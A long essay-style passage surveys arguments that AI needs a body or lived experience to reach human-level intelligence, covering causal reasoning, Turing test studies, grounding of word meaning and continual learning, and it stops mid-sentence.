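His example for the third premise is John Snow, a London physician who suspected around 1850 that cholera spread through water. There were 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, which drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames, compared with 37 for the Lambeth Company's customers and 59 for the rest of London. Snow also had a suspect water pump closed, and the epidemic ended.

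This example does not support the third premise very well. Snow compared households that already had different water companies, rather than assigning companies to them. The comparison was convincing because both companies had pipes in many of the same streets, so their customers were otherwise much alike. Closing the pump was a real intervention, but Snow acknowledged that new cases had already fallen sharply by then. Fjelland's other medical example has the same problem. He explains that nobody wanted to wait decades for a randomised trial of smoking, so researchers compared people with lung cancer to people without it.

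The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out when observations of this kind are enough. He writes $do(C)$ for bringing $C$ about, as opposed to merely finding that $C$ is the case. Suppose that poverty affects both which company a household uses and how likely its members are to die. If $z$ stands for the household's level of wealth, then

$$P(E\mid do(C)) = \sum_z P(E\mid C, z)\,P(z)$$

This means comparing poor households with poor ones and rich with rich, then weighting each comparison by how common such households are. The result is correct only if $z$ covers everything that influences both the choice of company and the risk of death, which the data alone cannot guarantee. Someone has to supply assumptions about how the world works, often based on earlier interventions.

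A more careful version of the third premise is that nobody can learn about causes from correlations without either assumptions or interventions. This is true, but learners do not have to carry out the interventions themselves. Most people who know that dirty water spreads cholera never tested it; they read about it or somebody told them. Developers train LLMs on text that contains many reports of other people's interventions.

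### Machines that intervene

The fourth premise was doubtful even in 2020. Fjelland himself describes how AlphaGo improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In each game, the program chose moves and learned from the results. He could reply that a Go board is not the world, but *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes a laboratory robot called Adam that formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and ran experiments to test them.

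In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that learning about causes requires interaction with an environment that responds consistently, but not necessarily a physical one. For example, a program can change one line of code, run the code again and check whether the error is gone. Fjelland quotes a physicist's description of an experiment as "jiggling one part of Nature and watching how other parts respond", and the program does much the same with software.

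ARC-AGI-3 tests how well current systems learn by intervening. It is a set of games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the setup the foundation uses to compare systems. The best score at the test's release in March was about 0.5%. A high score shows that a system with no body can learn by intervening, but the games are small and obey fixed rules, so it does not show that a model could find the cause of an outbreak.

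Fjelland also relies on what Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the "mini-Turing test" in *The Book of Why* (2018). To pass, a machine has to answer causal questions correctly and as easily as a three-year-old. Pearl and Mackenzie thought that the machine-learning programs of the time worked almost entirely by association because they had no model of reality. Fjelland objects that nobody has a model of reality and that the problem is the lack of a body. But Pearl and Mackenzie let the builders encode the story behind the questions in any convenient form. The machine does not have to learn the story from experience, so failing the test would not show that it failed for lack of experience.

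Two studies from 2023 tested LLMs on causal reasoning. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, found that methods based on OpenAI's models correctly identified which of two things causes the other in 97% of cases. The pairs included altitude and temperature, a relationship explained in geography textbooks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, by Jin and colleagues, described correlations between unnamed variables and tested whether models could work out what followed about causes. The seventeen models did little better than chance. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between the tasks still matters, because knowing causes other people have found is easier than working out new ones.

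### From Mitsuku to language models

Fjelland asked the chatbot Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. The program answered correctly and called the question dumb. When he asked why it was dumb, the program changed the subject, and when he tried again it replied, "Why do I exist?" Fjelland writes that any child could have explained why, and he concludes that computers fail because they are not in the world.

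Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for the most human-like program, five times, but it worked mainly by matching the user's text against patterns its author had written by hand. Its failure was good evidence about programs of that type but weak evidence about future ones. Fjelland's diagnosis can be checked with a rule he quotes from John Stuart Mill: if two cases differ in only one circumstance, and something happens in one but not the other, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. An LLM also lacks a body, but it can explain why someone might find the handshake question silly. So the lack of a body was not enough to make Mitsuku fail.

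Fjelland also argued that computers could not pass the full Turing test. In Turing's 1950 version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) separates Turing's criterion from a prediction that people often confuse with it. The criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman and the man pretends to be the woman. The prediction was that around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

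The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with LLMs. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes their study as the first to test LLMs rigorously by Turing's method. Nearly 500 people took part, some students and others recruited through a paid research platform, according to *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة* in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, and a separate replication allowed up to 15. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. With similar instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the people it competed against.

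Without the detailed persona, the two models fell to 36% and 38%, so they could pass as human, but usually only when told how. The judges also made mistakes, picking ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, over a real person about 23% of the time. *The Embodied Hijack* discusses an evolved human bias towards detecting agency in uncertain cases, which might make a machine seem more human than it is. That bias should matter more when the judge talks to one partner than when the judge compares a machine with a real person. *Who are you?* reports on a one-partner version of the test with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in 60% of games against a bot.

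If machines lack culture, the lack might be easier to notice in a smaller language community. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with Finnish judges and predicted that they would identify the LLM more often than Americans did in comparable studies. The LLM passed this test too, although the paper notes that other versions of the Turing test have produced different results.

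LLMs have passed the Turing test, at least in its short form, though Fjelland thought no computer could pass it without being in the world. A defender of Fjelland's argument can say that a few minutes of chat measure how human a machine seems and very little of what it can do, and I think that is fair. But then the defender can no longer use the Turing test as evidence that a machine needs a body.

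### Giving a machine a childhood

An obvious reply to Fjelland is to build a machine that does grow up in the world. Turing proposed something close to this in the same 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages. A teacher would train the machine with rewards and punishments, and it would also learn from other experience.

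Turing saw that a machine could not be brought up quite like a normal child. It might have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fetch coal, and other children would make fun of it at school. He did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had been educated. He thought education required communication in both directions between teacher and pupil. At the end of the paper he proposed trying two ways to start, one with an abstract activity such as chess and the other with the best sense organs money could buy and lessons in English. This complicates Denning's charge that Turing sent AI down the wrong path in 1950, because Turing thought intelligence required learning from experience, even if it did not require a normal body.

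LLMs have more or less reversed Turing's order, since they learn from text first and get a body later, if at all. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had an OpenAI model steer a small robot without any training in simulated environments or on sensorimotor experience. The model received low-resolution pictures from the robot's point of view and chose from a fixed set of actions to complete tasks such as finding and touching a toy. Spinelli and Martins report signs of an internal model of the physical world, which they take as a challenge to the view that such a model requires a body. They call the study exploratory, and choosing "turn left" from a list takes much less physical skill than working a hand.

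*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) comes closer to Dreyfus, hypothesizing that a body is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. It points out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human intelligence evolved from the intelligence of animals that had to move around in the world. That is a good reason to study bodies but a weak reason to think they are necessary, since all the agreed examples also consist of living cells and need to eat. Bakshi warns against treating human intelligence, a sample of one, as the definition of intelligence. Bakshi lists embodiment among the twenty-three requirements but judges that the strong version of the claim goes beyond the evidence.

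If AGI required a childhood, that would slow AI development but not make AGI impossible. Engineers would have to raise only one robot, because they can copy its weights into a thousand others of the same design.

### Having something to lose

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a stronger form of the objection in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that only living things can have anything at stake. Giving a robot wheels, cameras and a patient teacher would not answer this objection. An organism, they argue, lives in a "large world", where most situations are ill-defined and almost anything might turn out to matter, so it has to work out what a problem is before it can solve it. What is relevant depends on the creature. A paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium has to drill through it as if it were thick syrup, whereas the porpoise hardly notices the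 thickness and needs a streamlined shape.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a feature of a situation is relevant to an agent if it helps or hinders the agent's own goals, and that an agent has goals of its own only if it must keep making and repairing itself to avoid dying. On their account, a bacterium meets this condition because it falls apart if it stops doing so, but an algorithm does not, because it gets its purpose from people and exists in a "small world" whose rules people have laid down. They conclude that only organisms are true agents and that cognition is not computation.

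Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right about what makes something a true agent, it would not follow that a machine must perform worse. On their account, a bacterium is a true agent and a route planner is not, yet only the route planner can plan a journey. People also routinely judge relevance in matters that have nothing to do with staying alive, as when a mathematician notices that an old lemma might help with a proof. Jaeger and colleagues do make one claim about performance, that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules do not precode "explicitly or implicitly". But if "implicitly" covers everything a network might work out from its training, it is hard to say which problems the claim excludes.

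Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, distinguish agency from performance more clearly. They hold that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own norms, and be the sustained source of its interactions with its environment. They argue that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks". But they also say that LLMs achieve results very similar to those that require high intelligence in people, and they criticise writers who dismiss the technology as mere statistics.

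The Heideggerian version of the objection has changed in a similar way. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, and that transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, can pick out what matters in a context. The objection is to how they do it. For each earlier token $i$, the attention mechanism computes a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

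$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one word means giving less to another. Everything that matters is measured on the same scale. For Heidegger, by contrast, things matter to people because people will die and cannot do everything. He calls this concern with one's own life *Care*. Shakeri argues that a machine without Care can never question its goal. A hospital program told to cut costs might deny treatment to expensive patients without feeling that something had gone wrong.

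Shakeri says that the argument does not compete with the usual statistical explanations of why systems fail, which limits what it can predict. A human manager may enforce the same policy despite feeling uneasy, as Shakeri grants, and a programmer could add a rule that stops the software from denying urgent care. Shakeri does make one prediction. Image generators sometimes draw trousers with three legs, which Shakeri attributes to their having no world in which trousers are for wearing, a lack that more data or larger models will not, in principle, fix. Newer generators make this sort of mistake much less often, though they still have no bodies.

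Ma and Narayanan answer the biological argument by treating survival as a very difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment. In their view, survival requires intelligence because it is difficult, so a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment would require it too. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that none of these needs a body, although all except prediction need *grounding*, a connection between symbols and the things they are about.

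Ma and Narayanan's example is an LLM agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes, compares what different kinds of work bring in, and moves to the most profitable. But a human helper transfers the money and gets the agent past checks designed to keep bots out, so the agent still relies on someone with a body for some steps. Their conclusion also depends partly on how they define intelligence. When critics say that a feel for physical things requires a body, Ma and Narayanan reply that this may be true but that intelligence doesn't require such a feel. That reply doesn't work if the goal is a machine that matches people on every cognitive task, including judging whether a stack of boxes will fall. They argue that a machine could learn this from images and sound, but they concede that having a body may be the only tractable way. If so, the first AGI might be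 a robot even if AGI is possible in principle without a body.

### People with severe lifelong impairments

If human intelligence depends on a particular kind of bodily experience, people who have never had that experience should lack the corresponding intelligence. Helen Keller, Turing's example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but she learned language by touch, earned a degree and wrote books. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. The participants could recognise and interpret other people's hand movements normally, although they had never made such movements. So people can apparently understand an action such as hammering without ever having done it.

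Perhaps the hardest case for Dreyfus is a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never used her hands. She could not read Braille, so other people had read to her all her life. Sacks found her exceptionally intelligent and well read. Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, cited her as evidence that a person can acquire common sense with very little of the usual bodily experience. Dreyfus replied in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that she still had feelings and a body that could move about in the world, so she could share other people's way of life to some extent. The sociologist Harry Collins took her case to show that immersion in a community's talk matters much more than the details of one's body.

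Collins's reading seems better to me. Dreyfus's reply is possible, but it leaves very little of the body as necessary, and a robot might have most of that, apart from the feelings. But these cases don't support the idea that reading alone is enough. Keller made her breakthrough when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other, and Madeleine had a family who talked with her for sixty years. Both women were also alive, with hunger, pain and people they loved, so their cases don't refute the argument of Jaeger and colleagues. No human case could, because there has never been a person without a living body.

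## Whether meaning can be learned from text and recordings of life

Helen Keller learned the word "water" while feeling water run over her hand. A language model trained only on text is exposed to the word in millions of sentences, near "glass", "boil" and "drown", but never to water itself. It lacks grounding, the link between words and things. Some critics think that no amount of text could supply this link, and a few doubt that recordings of people's lives could either.

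### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known version of the argument. They separate the form of language, which is the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want someone to shut the window. Bender and Koller call what a speaker wants to get across the *communicative intent*. If $E$ is the set of all expressions and $I$ the set of all intents, meaning is a relation

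$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

On this account, meaning is a set of pairs $(e, i)$, each matching an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding a remark means getting from $e$ to the right $i$. A model that learns by predicting text is given expressions but no intents, so by this argument it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it mostly has to be friendly and consistent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't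 know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often praised A's ideas, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

Bender and Koller argue that giving the octopus more messages would make no difference, and they offer another example. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever showing it what a program does when it runs, and then asks it for a program's output. They agree that this would be unfair, and their point is that it would be unfair because the training data never contained the necessary information.

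Bender and Koller concede that real code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, which specify what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding. Ordinary text contains something similar. A recipe describes what happens if the butter gets too hot, and a novel often reports both what a character said and what she wanted. A description of an intent gives a learner evidence about which intents go with which expressions, even if, as Bender and Koller could answer, it is only more text.

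### Caring, promising and believing

Denning and Rousse's column in Communications of the ACM, "Can Machines Be in Language?", is more about what people do with words than about what words refer to. On their account, a plumber who promises to come on Thursday takes on an obligation that should guide what he does that day, and if he doesn't turn up, his customer will be angry and trust him less. He can make a promise because he cares about something, such as his good name or her flooded kitchen. He also has to read her mood before telling her what the job will cost. Both of them rely on a background of custom and earlier conversation that neither could spell out. Denning and Rousse hold that machines don't care about anything, so they can't make commitments and can only predict the words people use to make them. They point out that when an LLM causes damage, we blame its designers.

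A booking program could still do much of the plumber's part. It could offer Thursday, record the agreement, send somebody, and apologise if they were late. Denning and Rousse accept that a statistical model could keep track of agreements, but say it lacks the common sense, bodily presence and emotional sensitivity that promises require. Common sense and tact affect how well the program does the job, and researchers can test for them. Whether a promise binds the program is a moral and legal matter, and the promise can bind the firm that runs it instead. Denning and Rousse also think LLMs are unlikely to be able to infer the background that people never write down. This argument is weaker, because LLMs have already picked up unstated rules of grammar.

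In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) makes the narrower claim that a bare LLM has no beliefs. When it answers "Burundi" to the question of which country is south of Rwanda, it has computed which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model can also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. For Shanahan, a system has beliefs only if it can tell truth from falsehood and revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. The bare model can do neither, though a larger system built around it might.

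Shanahan does not claim that a system based on an LLM could never have beliefs. He treats reasoning differently from belief, because a logical argument can be valid whatever its words refer to. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. So a machine that lacks grounding could still be excellent at logic, although Shanahan has other reasons to distrust the reasoning of LLMs.

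Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, think that data could never capture a language. They take the *enactive* view, which treats language as something people do together, with gestures, pauses and tone of voice, in situations where they have something to lose. A transcript of two neighbours chatting in a lift leaves most of this out. Birhane and McGann compare talking to an LLM with playing a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks, but where objects blur up close because the game has no more detail to show. They argue that LLMs similarly give vague or invented answers when pressed for specifics. They conclude that nobody can use an LLM to understand or navigate the real world, because nothing reliably keeps its text consistent with that world.

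That conclusion is too strong. People who write about the world mostly try to describe it correctly, so a model that predicts their text well will often get the facts right, as with Burundi. The conversation that Birhane and McGann use to show a chatbot losing track also dates from April 2023. They compare treating LLM output as human language to treating an Airbus as a guide to how hummingbirds fly. The comparison illustrates their claim that people and LLMs work differently, but it also shows that different mechanisms can produce flight.

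Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, try to derive predictions from this kind of philosophy. Following Heidegger, they trace *hallucinations*, the fluent falsehoods that models produce, to the lack of a sense of time, mood and care, which they think keep human understanding stable. If someone asks how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, an LLM may describe the influence in detail, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They admit that leading models are now less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to added checks that only mask the defect. But if they treat every corrected error as a masked one, no improvement could count against their theory. They also argue that a transformer cannot withhold an answer, because it has to generate another token. However, the next tokens can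 be "I don't know", and training affects how often a model generates them.

### Feeling something and getting it right

These arguments mix the question of whether a machine feels anything with the question of whether it handles meaning competently. Competence here includes answering correctly, doing what someone asked for, and noticing when a remark makes no sense.

A woman born without a sense of smell still knows what "the smell of sour milk" means, that other people find the smell unpleasant, and that the milk should go down the sink. She can't sniff the carton to find out whether the milk is sour. A chemical sensor could do that for her, and nobody supposes that the sensor experiences a smell. Neither using the words competently nor detecting sour milk requires experiencing the smell.

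Human-level performance requires only competence, so felt experience matters to it only if some task can't be done well without feeling anything. Bender and Koller separate competence from feeling more clearly than most. They define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, which need not involve any feeling, and they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Searle, by contrast, assumes that the man in his room gives perfect answers. Denning and Rousse say that machines have no emotions and so no means of developing a sensibility for them. This moves too quickly from a lack of feeling to a lack of competence, because a program with no moods might still recognise an angry customer.

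### Smelling a flower and defining justice

If bodily experience matters to meaning, machines without it should do worst on the parts of a word's meaning that involve the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words that people had rated in two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on seven scales that do not directly mention the senses, such as how exciting or how pleasant each word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. Four models then rated the words under matching instructions, four times each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

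Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly bodily | How exciting is "flower"? | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
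| Movement | How much do you experience a flower using your torso? | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The match gets worse from the top row to the bottom, as the critics would expect. But GPT-4, which has no body, passed this check on six of the eleven bodily scales, though finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because movement depends more on having a body, or because people write about it less. If the second explanation is right, other kinds of data could help.

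Images apparently did help, since GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and about 26% between Google's two models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and their developers have published little about how they trained them.

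Comparing one scale at a time can miss how words relate to each other. People may rate both pasta and roses highly for smell, but pasta is much more like noodles. Researchers therefore treat a word's ratings as coordinates and calculate the distance between two words $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - b_k)^2}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two words' ratings on scale $k$. The researchers do this for every pair of words, first with people's ratings and then with the model's, rank the pairs by each set of results, and compare the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

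On this measure, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 0.192 on the bodily meaning of English words. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words, and the score rose to 0.724. When they trained it on Dutch ratings instead, the English score rose to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

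So a system without a body can close much of this gap by training on people's ratings of a couple of thousand words. But it may partly have learned how to fill in the questionnaire. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory information in the form of questions and answers, its ratings hardly improved. A person who learned from questions and answers how strongly a lemon smells to people could also rate it from 0 to 5.

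A rating scale also specifies what the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) removed this help by giving 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, abstract words such as "justice" and asking for the properties or situations that came to mind, as psychologists had previously asked people. Another model sorted the answers into sensations and movements, inner states, social matters, and word associations. Chlapanis and colleagues then compared how often each category came up for each word.

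The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models listed too many associated words and too few feelings, and larger models did no better. A second experiment with a different set of words and categories gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. When the models rated 751 nouns on scales such as emotion and morality, the best reached 0.76, not far from people's 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside Google's Gemma models and found patterns of activity that tracked some of these categories. Strengthening a pattern made the model list more properties of that kind.

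The models evidently have much of the information but don't produce it unprompted as people do. How much this matters depends on the task. A speechwriter who wants an audience to care about justice should think of an example such as a man who spent ten years in prison for someone else's crime, without being told to include emotion. A user can ask a model for such an example, but only if the user realises that the draft needs one. The human figure is also a demanding standard because it compares the averages of two groups, and a single person would probably fall well short of it too.

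### One childhood and one week

Recordings of people's lives contain much that text leaves out. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues described in *Science* a network trained on about 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of six months and just over two years. This was roughly 1% of the child's waking life. The network received still images from the video, paired with transcripts of what people were saying to the child at the time. Training adjusted its weights so that it gave similar lists of numbers to an image and the words that accompanied it, and different lists to mismatched images and words.

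The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, whereas guessing would give 25%. When they trained the network on randomly paired images and words instead, it did about as well as guessing.

This result is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument. They argue that a learner given English text and many photographs, with no connection between the two, could never answer questions about a photograph. Vong's network had that connection, because people tend to say "ball" when a ball is in view. Bender and Koller also report an experiment in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief interaction with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. The network's input was much more like television, and it still learned some words, so a machine doesn't necessarily need the conditions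 that a child needs.

The network needed far less data than an LLM. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. But the network also learned much less, mainly the names of some visible things. It did not learn how to hold a conversation or what people do with a ball. People had already transcribed the speech, and the child had helped by looking at whatever was interesting. In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words to things, so the first result was not peculiar to one child's home. These networks still relied on a child to point the camera.

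The EgoLife project, also from 2025, tested whether machines could interpret a life they had not been part of. Six people wore camera glasses while living together for a week, recording about 300 hours of video. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about events, habits and relationships in the house. The best systems in the original study answered fewer than half correctly.

A low score on EgoLife could mean that a system failed to understand the scene or that it failed to find it, because the answer may depend on a few seconds of video from several days earlier. Later systems have done better by searching the recordings in several steps. The questions also indicate what to look for, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can notice things without being asked, as a housemate has to when the milk is running low.

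### What the octopus could work out

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that scientists are often in much the same position as the octopus. Astronomers could not visit the planets or move them. They recorded points of light in the sky and looked for theories that would explain the record. Kepler relied heavily on Tycho Brahe's observations. A vast number of theories would fit the messages on the cable, but the octopus could use *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simpler theory if all else is equal.

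Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could begin with the tides. If certain words come up whenever the water is high, they probably have something to do with the sea, and from there the octopus might decode conversations about the moon and eventually physics. Someone could object that the octopus is then not learning from text alone, since it observes the tides directly. Guerzhoy then suggests that constants such as $\pi$ might serve as a starting point instead. He claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus could not succeed.

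One of Bender and Koller's predictions has already failed. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", but Guerzhoy points to a 2023 study in which small models learned to add from examples written as text. Bender and Koller had also argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This doesn't follow, because there are also infinitely many sums, and a system that has learned to add doesn't need to memorise them all.

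In the thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU", a person called A is being attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The paper also tried this request on GPT-2, and one answer advised punching the bear and running to the store. Later models give much more sensible advice. They don't need to recognise a stick to do so, because A is holding the sticks and can connect the word to the thing herself. An emergency operator who tells a caller how to stop a wound from bleeding relies on the caller in the same way, because he cannot see the wound.

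Occam's razor has limits. Suppose the octopus has two theories of the islands that are mirror images of each other. Both could fit every message, and neither is simpler. Text may therefore show how "left" relates to "right", "hand" and "turn" without showing which side is left. A single labelled photograph of a person facing the camera would show that.

### Pictures, sound and action

Many current models learn from pictures and sound as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that a machine could learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. In *polly wants a better argument*, segyges complains that people still use Bender and Koller's argument to dismiss all LLMs, including those that meet its own conditions for grounding. Some evidence also suggests that pictures help with more than naming things. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs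 Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) reports that models that handle both images and text formed concepts of objects similar to those of people.

Shanahan doubts that adding pictures is enough. A model that correctly says "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the background, much as Fjelland's wolf detector responded to snow. A person who isn't sure can walk over and look inside the kennel. Shanahan thinks it would be less problematic to say that a system has beliefs if it could make a guess about a picture, check it (perhaps by asking someone) and learn from its mistakes. Most of the systems he knew of in early 2023 did not work this way.

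A robot can check some of its guesses by acting on them. Shanahan discusses SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model helps to control a robot that does household tasks. If someone reports a spilled drink, the language model estimates how useful each possible action would be. A separate part of the system uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether the robot can carry out the action at that moment. The robot then chooses the action with the highest product:

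$$\text{score} = \text{usefulness} \times \text{feasibility}$$

For example, picking up a sponge might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility because there is no sponge nearby, for a combined score of 0.06. Picking up a paper towel might score 0.4 and 0.8, for a combined score of 0.32, so the robot chooses the towel. This connects the words to things the robot can see and pick up.

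Shanahan grants that one could call this grounding, but points out that the language model had learned its language from text alone, without talking to anyone or taking part in shared activities. The robot also used language only to take instructions and describe its own actions. More varied work and more people to talk to could narrow the difference between a robot's use of language and a person's. The robot would also have to learn from what happened to it. If it picks up a yellow bath toy instead of a sponge on Monday, and neither its weights nor its stored notes change, it is likely to make the same mistake on Tuesday.

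## Whether machines can keep learning from their own experience

Most deployed models have fixed weights, so a robot running on one can learn from Monday's mix-up with the bath toy only if its software stores a note about it. People get better at a job mostly by doing it, and several prominent researchers and writers think machines won't match people at work until they can learn this way too. This engineering form of the argument from lived experience doesn't depend on claims about bodies, feelings or culture, and most of its proponents expect engineers to solve the problem.

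### The saxophone lesson

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but it didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, whereas with a model he could only reword the instructions.

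He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. Each pupil tries once, makes a mistake and goes home, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next pupil to read. No pupil learns to play this way, however good the notes become, because each one is picking up the instrument for the first time.

The comparison fits some jobs better than others. Playing the saxophone is a bodily skill that is hard to convey in words, but an accountant who takes over a colleague's clients can learn a lot from a good handover file. In reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that some simple further training would probably solve Patel's own podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made it a convenient feature. He also thought that models were failing at most useful work for other reasons, such as getting confused.

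Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. So he thinks the current lack of this ability delays AGI without ruling it out. He also expects very fast change once AI can learn this way, because copies of one model could pool what they learn in different jobs.

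Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has a similar view of *agents*, which are LLMs equipped with software that lets them act, for example by running code or sending emails. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), that people can't tell an agent something and count on it to remember. He considers this one of several problems that are difficult but solvable in about a decade.

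### Context and notes

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning in a way that covers all the options. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $s$ for whatever the system stores outside them, and $e$ for its latest experience. Learning is a procedure $U$ that updates the weights, the store or both:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

A system with frozen weights can still learn in this sense, but only by changing $s$.

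Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order flour, answer customers and plan the baking. The owner tells it that the flour always comes late after a bank holiday. The simplest option is to leave her remark in the context window, where the agent can use it immediately. Karpathy compares the window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He says a model that answers questions about a book from its weights is often roughly right, but does much better with the chapter in its window.

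Patel worked out how different these two kinds of storage are. Meta trained the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the model has room for

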